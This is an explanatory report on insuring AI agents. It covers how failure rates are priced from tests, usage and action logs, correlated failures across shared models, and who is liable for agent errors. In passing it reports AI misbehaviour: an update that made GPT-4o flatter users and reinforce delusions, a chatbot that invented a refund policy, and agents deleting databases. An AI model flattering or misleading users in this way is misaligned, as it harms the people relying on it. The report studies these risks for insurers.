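No live use of the full standard was publicly known by early December 2026, and most of the response has come from other researchers. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) treats the standard as a complement to a finer-grained system that prices each action before the agent takes it. If the price exceeds what remains of a fixed reserve, the system substitutes a safer action, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve. Chen compared four settings, including a database and an airline's customer service. The reserve needed to let agents carry out half of their consequential actions was 22 times as large in the most demanding setting as in the least demanding one. An underwriter would therefore probably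 need a different collateral curve for each kind of work.

Hua and colleagues themselves regard risk modelling as the bottleneck. An underwriter that overestimates the risk makes good deployers post unnecessary collateral, while one that underestimates it goes bankrupt, leaving the guarantee worthless. The failure rate is an input to the standard, so others have to estimate it. Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the risk from frontier AI agents was still "largely unpriced".

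In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing model. They argue that nobody can insure a general-purpose agent as such, because the same action may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank. An insurer can cover only an agent in a defined role, with limited permissions and a record of similar jobs. Their method prices each job using a log of the agent's actions and the value of what the customer has exposed. On simulated customers, charging everyone who used the same product one price gave an average error of $17,700 per job, and their method reduced this to $569. But Xu and colleagues also used their own rules to generate the losses that the prices were meant to match, so the test could not show how well the method would predict real claims.

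## Pricing: estimating how often an AI system fails and what it costs

The Agentic Risk Standard requires a failure rate but does not supply one. Actuaries use past claims to estimate such rates for cars, houses and doctors. AI insurers have very few past claims, so researchers have proposed basing prices on tests, usage records and logs of each agent's actions.

### Pricing from past claims

To price a stable risk, an actuary needs two averages. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, such as one car insured for one year. Severity is the average cost of a claim. If 20,000 cars produce 1,100 claims in a year at an average cost of $4,000, the frequency is 5.5% and the expected loss is $220 per car. The actuary adjusts the expected loss for inflation and for accidents that drivers have yet to report, adds a loading, and quotes a price for the next year.

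The estimate becomes more reliable as claims accumulate. If claims are independent, the observed frequency after 1,100 claims has about a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true one. After 11 claims, it has the same chance of being within about 50%. An actuary with few customers therefore combines those customers' record with that of a larger, similar group, and gives the customers' own record more weight as it grows.

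All this assumes that next year's risks will resemble last year's. Xu and colleagues note that AI agents have no history of closed claims yet. Reports of AI accidents cannot replace that history, because they leave out the jobs that went well. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that calculating a failure rate also requires a record of exposure, such as hours worked or tool calls made. Ten deleted databases would be much more alarming in 1,000 jobs than in ten million.

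Agents also change faster than claims arrive. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would be an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. Customers give more capable agents new work, so an agent that drafted emails when the policy began may be making payments by the time it ends. Attackers also try new tricks when old ones fail, so a low rate of past losses may only mean that nobody has yet found one that works.

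Severity is also hard to estimate because, according to Pan and colleagues, most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 failures cost $400 and the other costs $10 million. The true average is about $10,400, but there is a 90% chance that an insurer's first 100 claims will all be for $400.

### What 300 clean tests can establish

Testing is the obvious substitute for claims data. If an agent fails each test task independently with probability p, its chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and smaller when p is higher, so 300 tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

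Suppose a company will use the agent for 100,000 tasks a year, and each failure costs $500. At a failure rate of 1%, it should expect 1,000 failures and a loss of $500,000. But the tests are also consistent with a rate of 0.01%, which would mean 10 failures and a loss of $5,000. To cover losses at the higher rate, an insurer would have to charge $5 per task, which is more than the fee for many agents' work. If it charged 5 cents, it might pay out 100 times what it collected.

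| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected yearly loss at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $500,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $50,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $5,000 |

The insurer need not price at the upper bound, but any other choice depends on what it believed before the tests. If it initially considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, its average estimate after 300 tests without a failure would be 1 in 302, and the expected loss would be about $166,000. An insurer that already knew that similar agents were reliable would reach a lower figure from the same tests.

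A model update puts earlier test results in doubt, because a version that is better on average may still fail at something the previous one handled. Pan and colleagues treat evidence of reliability as expired once the model, its tools or the documents it consults have changed. AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer) gives a longer list of changes that should trigger a new assessment, including new prompts, permissions, customers and threats. The list appears in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. If a developer updated its model every month and an insurer wanted 30,000 tests without a failure each time, the insurer would run 360,000 tests a year to cover 100,000 real tasks.

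### More practice than any surgeon gets

Running 30,000 trials is more practical with software than with a person. A surgeon may perform a few hundred operations a year, each on a different patient, and no insurer could arrange that many rehearsals. An AI agent can attempt a task thousands of times overnight on a copy of a company's systems, where mistakes do no damage. An underwriter could therefore learn much more about an agent before insuring it than a malpractice insurer ever learns about a doctor.

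Heavy testing helps most when the task is narrow, software can recognise a failure, and the test cases resemble the customer's real ones. Currency exchange meets these conditions fairly well. Testers can also concentrate on the cases most likely to cause trouble, a form of accelerated testing. Suppose one transfer in 100 involves an ambiguous account number, and the agent never fails on the others. If the agent then passes 300 tests on ambiguous numbers, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.01%, the same as if it had passed 30,000 ordinary tests. This works only if the testers are right about which transfers are safe.

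Testing is much less useful for estimating how large losses will be or how often attackers will cause them. A test can show that an agent sometimes emails medical records to the wrong patient, but not how much a court would award. Testers also cannot draw a representative sample of the attacks that people will invent after the policy begins.

Records of real use can fill some of these gaps if they include how much the system was used. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report how far they drive and how often a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of these exits at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile fell at Cruise and Pony AI but not at Zoox. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its exits varied more from month to month than independent events would. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues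 could not distinguish the fall from chance. The companies would also have ranked differently by total exits than by exits per mile. Deployers of AI agents could keep similar records, with tasks or tool calls in place of miles. An insurer would still have to work out how many of the recorded events led to a loss, since most exits from autonomous mode are not crashes.

### How consistently agents perform

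*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements of agent reliability so far. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults.

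Reliability improved slightly over the 24 months, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate in customer service and close to zero on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a problem often failed when they tried it again. Most handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models' confidence matched their overall accuracy more closely, but was not consistently better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

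Insurers can manage an AI agent's failures more easily when they are consistent. Suppose two agents each fail at 10% of their work. If one always fails at the same kinds of task, the insurer can exclude those tasks or require a person to check them, but if the other fails at random, the insurer has no particular kind of task to exclude. Random failure also makes a single test weaker evidence of reliability. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task will pass one test nine times in ten, but will pass five in a row only 59% of the time.

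Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the customer-service tests, for every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules overall, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues caution that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they relied on a language model to judge violations. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The customer-service test is far too small to base a price on. Even a perfect score on all 130 runs would leave an upper bound of about 2.3% on the failure rate, and that figure assumes that five attempts at the same task are independent.

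### From an error rate to a loss

Some published error rates have little direct connection to insured losses, even when they are alarmingly high. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on factual questions they cannot answer correctly. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy, but at maximum effort Astra guessed on 59% of such questions. The firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, and its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had already attributed part of that model's progress to fewer such errors.

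The 59% applies only to questions Astra can't answer correctly, so an insurer that used it as the overall failure rate would greatly overestimate losses. Suppose a company's customers ask Astra 100,000 questions a year and it knows the answers to 99% of them. It would guess on about 590 of the other 1,000. If customers act on one in 100 of these wrong answers and lose $500 each time, the expected loss is about $2,950 a year. Applying the 59% to all 100,000 questions and assuming a $500 loss for each failure gives $29.5 million, which is 10,000 times too much.

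The score also depends on which questions the testers choose. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy when it revised the test in October, and most models' net scores fell. Premiums tied to those scores would have risen even though the models had not changed. The guessing rate is still useful for comparison, because if two models know the same amount, the one that guesses less will mislead fewer customers. Trout and colleagues likewise recommend benchmarks for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but not for pricing a particular system.

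### A premium from tests and usage

To set a price, Trout and colleagues propose testing the customer's own system and measuring how much the customer uses it. They give a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity comes from past incidents, including those caused by people, since a data leak can cost much the same whether a person or an AI system causes it. Probability comes from tests that imitate the customer's real work. Exposure is the amount of use, preferably measured directly, as some motor insurers measure driving with a device in the car. The next three terms adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and accumulation risk.

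The agent from the earlier example has a failure rate of 0.01% over 100,000 tasks, and each failure costs $500, so its expected loss is $5,000. If the insurer multiplies this by 0.8 because a person approves large payments, by 1.5 because the customer is a bank, and by 1.2 for accumulation risk, the result is $7,200. Setting aside 10% of the premium as profit brings the premium to $8,000. With the 1% upper bound as the failure rate, the premium would be $800,000. The adjustments affect the premium far less than the failure rate does, and the failure rate is what the insurer knows least about.

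The discount for safeguards could also count the benefit of the approval step twice if the failure rate was measured with that step in place. Trout and colleagues suggest using red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to find the largest plausible loss. But a larger loss may be possible even if these testers failed to cause one, so their results cannot set a firm ceiling.

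Cloud companies and foundation model developers would supply the usage data. They can already see which model version a customer runs, which tools its agents call, and how often safety filters block a request. The data would also show when a customer moves an agent from answering questions to giving financial advice, which an annual questionnaire would miss. The number of requests is a poor measure of the money at risk. AIUC suggests recording the largest transaction an agent can make, how quickly it can make transactions, and how long it would take to detect and reverse a mistake.

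### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues also ask whether frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) is going wrong less often per unit of use. Their index divides a measure of incidents by a measure of usage, with both set to 1 in 2023. The incident measure averages growth in publicly reported incidents, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts. The usage measure averages growth in users, messages, the amount of text models process, and companies' spending on AI models, with spending given double weight.

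By 2025, incidents had grown 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio with one or two of the data sources removed, and it fell in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception counted incidents using only company disclosures, and most of their 2023 figures were missing.

This is weak evidence that AI is becoming safer, and Trout and colleagues present it cautiously. The index has only three yearly values. It mixes actual harm with allegations and with misuse that companies stopped, and it relies heavily on consumer use although most insurance customers are businesses. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the public increasingly under-reports incidents as AI becomes routine. Removing one source at a time cannot detect under-reporting that affects several sources. The only comparison within a single company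 is less encouraging. At OpenAI, enforcement actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%.

Premiums might not fall even if AI systems caused fewer incidents per use. Trout and colleagues think that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false AI-generated statements had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If incidents per use fell by 80% while their average cost rose fivefold, the expected loss would stay the same.

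### One customer, one task, one log

A measured failure rate averages over jobs that may put very different sums at risk. Xu and colleagues therefore price each job separately, using the customer, the task and the log of the agent's actions. In their simulation, a customer whose agent only reads documents has $2,000 in assets at risk on average, compared with $250,000 for one whose agent handles finances. Even for the same customer, a job that only reads files is much safer than one that overwrites them.

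Software first scores every action in the log. The score reflects how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it acted, and how clearly the log would tie it to any harm. The software multiplies all of this by how hard the action is to undo, so reading a file scores zero. It combines the average score with the average of the riskiest fifth of actions into a single risk score R, and converts that into a probability of failure:

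p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6R − 3)))

The expected claim is then

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

S is the cost of a failure, D the deductible that the customer pays first, C the policy limit, and ρ the share of the remaining loss that the customer keeps. The factor v reduces the expected claim when it would be hard to prove that the agent caused the loss, and E averages over the possible costs. If p is 10%, v is 0.9, ρ is 20%, the deductible is $2,000 and a failure always costs $12,000, the expected claim is $720.

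The premium adds a charge for very bad outcomes:

premium = (1 + θ) × L + λ × CVaR₉₅ + administration

CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, θ is a proportional loading, and λ sets how much the customer pays towards the worst cases. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates how companies adopt AI, uses a similar structure of expected loss, a charge for stress losses, and expenses.

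In Xu and colleagues' main example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then updates a company's live database. The estimated chance of failure stays at 4.7% while the agent reads files, rises to 22.6% when it changes the live records without a trial run, and ends at 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the average of the worst cases is $18,327. The premium is $12,324, which is the expected loss plus 5% of that loss (θ = 0.05), 30% of the worst-case average (λ = 0.3) and $50 for administration.

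Xu and colleagues calculate that Hua and colleagues' formula would charge a premium of about $3,732, which they call too low because it is less than the expected loss. The comparison is unfair because, under the Agentic Risk Standard, the deployer's collateral pays part of any loss. The deployer would post about $16,100 on the collateral curve in Hua and colleagues' worked example. That leaves the underwriter with an expected loss of about $2,900, which the $3,732 premium covers.

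A more practical difficulty is that the $12,324 price depends on a risky step that nobody could see when the job began. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the premium as the agent works and pausing before dangerous steps, but a customer who wants to know the cost in advance would need a price based on logs of earlier jobs.

### How well the method works

Pricing error fell from $17,700 to $569 in a simulation of 25,000 jobs, where a single price for everyone was bound to do badly because expected losses varied so widely. A financial job had a 15% chance of a loss averaging $501,000, for an expected loss of about $75,000, while a document job's expected loss was about $290. The logs were also more informative than real ones would be, because the simulation generated the agent's actions from a hidden failure rate set for each job, with only a little noise added.

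The risk score did much worse on real logs. On 5,000 logs of coding agents, its AUC was 0.637, meaning it would rate a random failed job as riskier than a random successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same logs reached 67.6%, but Xu and colleagues preferred their own score because a claims adjuster can see why it is high. The test also checked only whether the score predicted failed coding tasks, and many failed tasks cost nobody anything.

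An expert reviewed 300 real logs that already carried suggested labels and left the labels on 295 unchanged. This supports the method's ordering of risks, although a reviewer who sees the suggested answer first is more likely to agree with it. The reviewed file marks the reasoning about losses as fully endorsed in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not confirm the dollar amounts, which they based on public incidents rather than insurance claims.

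The method looks more useful for deciding when a person should check an agent's work than for setting premiums. Accurate premiums moved the worst losses to the insurer without reducing them. Xu and colleagues then simulated a review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. On 1,000 coding logs, this rule led to reviews of 18.8% of jobs and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of jobs and left that average at $5,018. The logs recorded real agent actions, but the losses and the effectiveness of each review were assumptions.

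### Why a defined role is easier to insure

Xu and colleagues would insure agents only in defined roles because fixed tasks, tools and permissions make one job's log comparable with another's. Their theorem estimates how many logs an insurer needs before pricing from logs reliably beats charging one price per product. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the number grows with

B⁴ × d / Δ²

B is the largest possible claim, d is the number of features needed to describe a job, and Δ measures how much the customer and log details improve the price. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of logs required, while doubling the largest claim multiplies it by 16. A defined role keeps d small, whereas d has no natural limit for an agent that may do anything.

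The theorem shows when an insurer has enough data, but it does not prove that insurance is impossible with less. Knight described Lloyd's underwriters insuring a coronation with almost no data. Xu and colleagues concede that software could compress a general-purpose agent's behaviour into a manageable number of features. Their better argument is that, without a defined role for the agent, the customer cannot tell which activities the policy covers, and a claims adjuster cannot check why the insurer put a job in one risk group rather than another. An insurer relying on judgment might still cover such an agent at a high price and with a low limit.

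Changing the model can change the risk, even if the agent's role is narrow. The theorem assumes that all the logs come from the same process, so logs from before a major upgrade could be a poor guide to the risk afterward, even when the agent's tasks and permissions stay the same. Xu and colleagues recommend that policies state whether they cover a new model version, and that major upgrades trigger a new assessment or a revised premium.

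## When one defect causes many failures at once

Two copies of an AI model are more likely than two surgeons to make the same mistake on the same morning, because an update can reach every customer at once. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one cause produces losses across many policies at the same time. This risk can bankrupt even an insurer that has correctly estimated each customer's expected loss.

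### Ten thousand policies

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. The insurer expects 100 losses, or $10 million. The standard deviation of the total is

SD = L × √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Here n is the number of policies, p the chance of a loss and L its size. The new term, ρ, is the correlation between any two policies' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together.

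| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Number of independent policies that would be equally steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 million | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | $1.4 million | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | $10.0 million | 99 |
| 0.05 | $22.3 million | 20 |

Even at a correlation of 0.05, selling more policies barely helps. If one company has a loss, any other company's chance of a loss that year rises from 1% to about 6%. Each policy is correlated with 9,999 others, so these effects add up, and a pool of any size is no steadier than 20 independent policies.

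Xu and colleagues model the problem as a common shock, such as a bad model update, that hits the whole portfolio with probability q. If the average loss per policy is μ₀ in an ordinary year and μ₁ in a shock year, then as the insurer adds policies, the variance of the average loss approaches

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

If losses were independent, it would approach zero. Suppose 0.78% of the companies have a loss in an ordinary year, but once a century on average, a shared defect causes losses at 23% of them. The overall chance of a loss is still about 1%, and the correlation is about 0.05. At a premium of $1,300, the insurer collects $13 million a year. Ignoring running costs, it earns about $5.2 million in an ordinary year and loses $217 million in a shock year. It would need to save 42 years of ordinary profits to cover that loss, and the chance of a shock coming sooner is about one in three.

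An insurer ten times as large would collect ten times the premiums but also face ten times the loss. Xu and colleagues prove that if an insurer with a large portfolio holds less than μ₁ (here $23,000) in assets per policy, its chance of ruin is at least q, however many policies it adds.

Even with an accurate estimate of the correlation, the insurer would not know how bad a shock could be. A defect that hits 71% of customers once in 1,000 years gives the same 1% chance of a loss and the same correlation, but costs about $710 million instead of $230 million. Either shock would be slow to appear in claims data, since even the once-in-a-century one has a 90% chance of not happening in the insurer's first ten years.

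Sharing a model also correlates losses in years without a mass failure. If all 10,000 companies use the same model, and nobody knows whether its failure rate is 0.5% or 1.5%, the year's losses will be close to either $5 million or $15 million. More testing can reduce this uncertainty, but it can't rule out that a future update will introduce a new defect.

### Copies of one model and models from rival developers

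Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often models fail on the same difficult exam questions. When one model answered the questions repeatedly, its errors across attempts had a correlation of 0.80. Between six different models of similar accuracy, the correlation was 0.42. Copies of one model are therefore more likely to fail together than different models are, but the errors of different models are still far from independent.

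A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), also found shared errors across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. As models improve, they may therefore fail less often, but the remaining failures may be harder to diversify.

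In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used in the table's last column, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

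Similar patterns appear in forecasting and law. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

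Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. Chen gave 67 models from 21 companies 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on ten. Agents' work is usually more like the questions without options, because nobody gives agents a list that includes the right answer.

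An insurer should not put these correlations into its own formula, because the studies gave every model the same questions, while two policyholders seldom give their agents the same task on the same day. A shared weakness leads to many claims at once only if something exposes many agents to it together, such as an update, a spreading attack, or a new tax rule that thousands of agents misread in the same month. Insurers do not yet have the claims history to estimate how often that happens, so the 0.05 in the example is only an illustration.

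### Three developers and one faulty update

Many companies depend on the same few suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the business market for foundation models. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on. Many deployers also use the same applications and tools. For example, researchers found a single flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

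A deliberate change can also go wrong for everyone at once. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update about a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A court ruling could make thousands of deployers liable for something they all do, even if the software hasn't changed. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

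Shared vulnerabilities in AI agents had not caused a major loss as of July 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, so the best measured example comes from ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, a firm that models outages for insurers, estimated that the update disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and caused them $5.4 billion in direct losses, excluding Microsoft's. Delta Air Lines alone claimed $500 million, a figure that Xu and colleagues mark as disputed.

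Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, because many companies had large deductibles and low limits. Those terms helped insurers absorb the outage easily but left policyholders with most of the loss.

### Exclusions, limits and reinsurance

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying foundation model. In the example, this would spare the insurer most of the $230 million. But 2,300 companies would have no cover in the year they most needed it, and under standard contracts they could recover little from the developer.

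The exclusion that Trout and colleagues describe is also too broad for its purpose. It would apply to hallucinations, in which a model invents facts, as well as to outages and defects that affect many customers. A hallucination that harms one customer isn't an accumulation of losses, and it is one of the main risks customers want to insure against. An exclusion that applied only when the same defect had harmed at least, say, 100 policyholders would remove less cover. Either version would need good evidence of what caused a loss, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that, without proper logs, an insurer often can't tell whether it was the model or the customer's own settings.

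Limits leave some cover in place. If the insurer capped payouts at $50 million per defect, the 2,300 companies would each receive about $22,000 of their $100,000. Many policies also have an aggregation clause, which treats related losses as one, as Oregon's plan for lawyers does. Suppose an agent makes 100 related errors that cost its deployer $10,000 each, and the policy has a $25,000 deductible per loss. If the errors are separate losses, the insurer pays nothing. If they are one loss of $1 million, it pays $975,000 or the policy limit, whichever is lower. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies state whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss. Billions of dollars depended on a similar question after the September 11 attacks, when insurers disputed whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

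An insurer can pass the largest losses to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Suppose the reinsurer agrees to pay up to $200 million once the year's losses exceed $30 million. Its expected payment is about $2 million a year, or $200 per policy. If it had to set aside the full $200 million, and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for the risk, that would add $10 million a year, or another $1,000 per policy, which is as much as the fair premium for the whole policy.

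Reinsurers normally reduce this cost by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes. An AI defect could be another unrelated risk, provided the reinsurer does not cover too many insurers whose customers use the same models. To check, the reinsurer would need each insurer to report which models its customers use. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks this.

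Insurers could also add a surcharge for the worst cases, as Xu and colleagues' premium formula does, but premiums high enough to pay for the worst years would drive away many customers. In a simulation with the surcharge set at 30% of the worst-case average, premiums alone covered a year's claims and administration in only 23.8% of portfolios. Charging the full average raised this to 79.8%, but the share of jobs for which cover was worth buying fell from 79% to 52%. The simulated insurer had no capital or reinsurance, so a real one would do better.

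### A clearinghouse with too many defaults

The same problem would arise at a clearinghouse for AI agents. Suppose 50 deployers form one that, like the most heavily protected futures clearinghouses, can survive two defaults. Each deployer has a 1% chance per year of a default that costs $10 million more than its own collateral, so the default fund holds $20 million. If the defaults are independent, three or more will occur in only about 1.4% of years.

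Now suppose 20 of the deployers use the same model and a faulty update causes them all to default. The loss is $200 million, ten times the fund. The other 30 members, who had each contributed $400,000, would have to contribute another $6 million each. They might refuse or be unable to pay, particularly if customers had stopped using AI agents after the failure.

A futures clearinghouse has some natural protection against many members failing at once, because one trader's loss is another's gain. If a defective model deletes 20 companies' databases, no other member of an AI clearinghouse makes a matching gain. The clearinghouse could require more collateral from deployers that share a popular model, much as futures clearinghouses can require extra margin for large positions. But covering all 20 failures at once would mean setting aside $200 million for an event that might never happen.

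### Shared human errors, repairs and backup models

People in the same profession also share training and make some of the same mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten people labelling the same items were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Human errors are therefore not a fully independent baseline for AI errors, but in these comparisons they were still less correlated than the models'. Shared human mistakes can also cause harm more gradually. If many surgeons learn the same poor technique, no central update makes them all adopt it overnight, so they injure patients over many years and their insurers can raise premiums as claims arrive.

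A stronger reply is that developers can fix a defect in every copy of a model far faster than anyone could retrain every surgeon. Trout and colleagues point out that security researchers, not attackers, found most of the known vulnerabilities, and that developers often patch them quickly. A quick fix helps when a defect causes losses gradually. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 0.1% chance per day of losing $10,000 to the same defect. The expected loss is $100,000 a day, which adds up to $700,000 if the defect is fixed in a week and $36.5 million if it takes a year.

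A quick repair prevents much less of the damage when the losses happen all at once. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often needed someone to repair them by hand. Some defects also remain hidden, such as an error in tax returns that nobody notices until the first audits. And a developer can't update the copies of an open-weight model that customers have downloaded and run themselves.

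Using several models helps most against outages and faulty updates that affect only one developer. Trout and colleagues say most companies building on foundation models keep a backup model from another developer. A company can switch to the backup when its main model stops working, but it won't know to switch if the main model gives plausible wrong answers.

An insurer can also spread its customers across developers. Suppose the 0.05 correlation applies only to customers of the same developer, and losses at customers of different developers are independent. If three developers share 80% of the customers equally and many small ones serve the rest, two randomly chosen customers have about a 21% chance of using the same developer. The average correlation falls to about 0.011, and the standard deviation falls from $22 million to about $10 million. That is still ten times what it would be if all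 losses were independent, and it would be higher if different developers' models had the same weaknesses.

A deployer might instead use a second model to check the first. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong at once 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%, and at 0.26 it is 3.3%. The deployer could also reach 3.3% by keeping the pair with the 0.36 correlation and reducing each model's error rate to 8%.

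Those two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A deployer choosing a second model should therefore measure how often both models fail together on the deployer's own tasks, because belonging to different families is weak evidence that they will make different mistakes.

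## Professional error and software error: fault, deterrence and who answers

A liability insurer pays only if its policyholder is legally responsible for the loss. For a doctor, that usually depends on whether the treatment fell below the profession's standard of care. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so an injured person has to show that some company or person is liable for what the agent did. Courts could assign that liability in several ways, and an insurer cannot know what it is covering until they settle on one.

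### Reasonable care and customary care

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, writing in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of an inspector who followed an industry-standard checklist. The jury can still find the inspector negligent if it thinks the checklist was deficient. Otherwise a whole industry could avoid liability by being careless in the same way.

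When a doctor or lawyer is sued for malpractice, the jury may consider only whether the defendant followed the customs of the profession, which expert witnesses usually have to explain. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) points out that this "customary care" standard can be stricter or more lenient than the one a jury would set. A doctor can defend a treatment that most colleagues reject if a recognised minority uses it, and in many states a patient cannot sue until another doctor has certified that the claim has merit. In return, professionals cannot disclaim liability for malpractice by contract, the way software companies routinely do for their products.

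### Are AI developers professionals?

Courts have almost never held programmers liable for malpractice. Kaner (1996), in *Computer Malpractice*, counted between one and five successful suits in the United States, depending on how malpractice is defined. Malpractice suits usually failed because the law did not treat programming as a profession.

*Software as a Profession* (Choi 2020) argued that software development should be treated as a profession. In two cases where software had plainly failed, lawyers had no agreed account of what careful programmers would have done. Boeing's flight-control software, which relied on a single sensor, pushed two 737 MAX aircraft into fatal dives, killing 346 people. Boeing said it had followed the approved certification process. In Iowa, a small team had less than two months to build an app for reporting the results of the 2020 Democratic caucuses. Nobody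 tested it independently, and it failed on caucus night. The developers said their effort had been proportionate to a very simple app.

Choi proposed that courts defer to an occupation's customs when its science is too unsettled to determine the right choice, when even competent practitioners cause harm, and when society needs the service anyway. Programmers meet this test. It does not require licences, degrees or codes of ethics, because doctors had few of these when courts first developed malpractice law.

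Choi was less sure about AI developers. *AI Malpractice* argues that people who train neural networks make fewer decisions than programmers do. They choose a learning algorithm, some settings and the data, often copying choices that worked before, and training determines the rest. Testing is also more informative for neural networks. A conventional program can fail at any point in its code, but a neural network represents a smooth function, so its results on sample cases are some evidence of how it will handle similar ones. Experts might therefore agree on baseline standards, and juries could then apply ordinary reasonable care.

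For the near term, Choi recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The precedent is early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers whose summaries of the law influence judges, classed flying as ultrahazardous, partly because it was neither common nor essential. Strict liability for airlines faded as flying became safer and more ordinary. Choi expected liability for AI to change in a similar way, with malpractice rules applying where experts still disagree and a reasonable-care standard where they agree.

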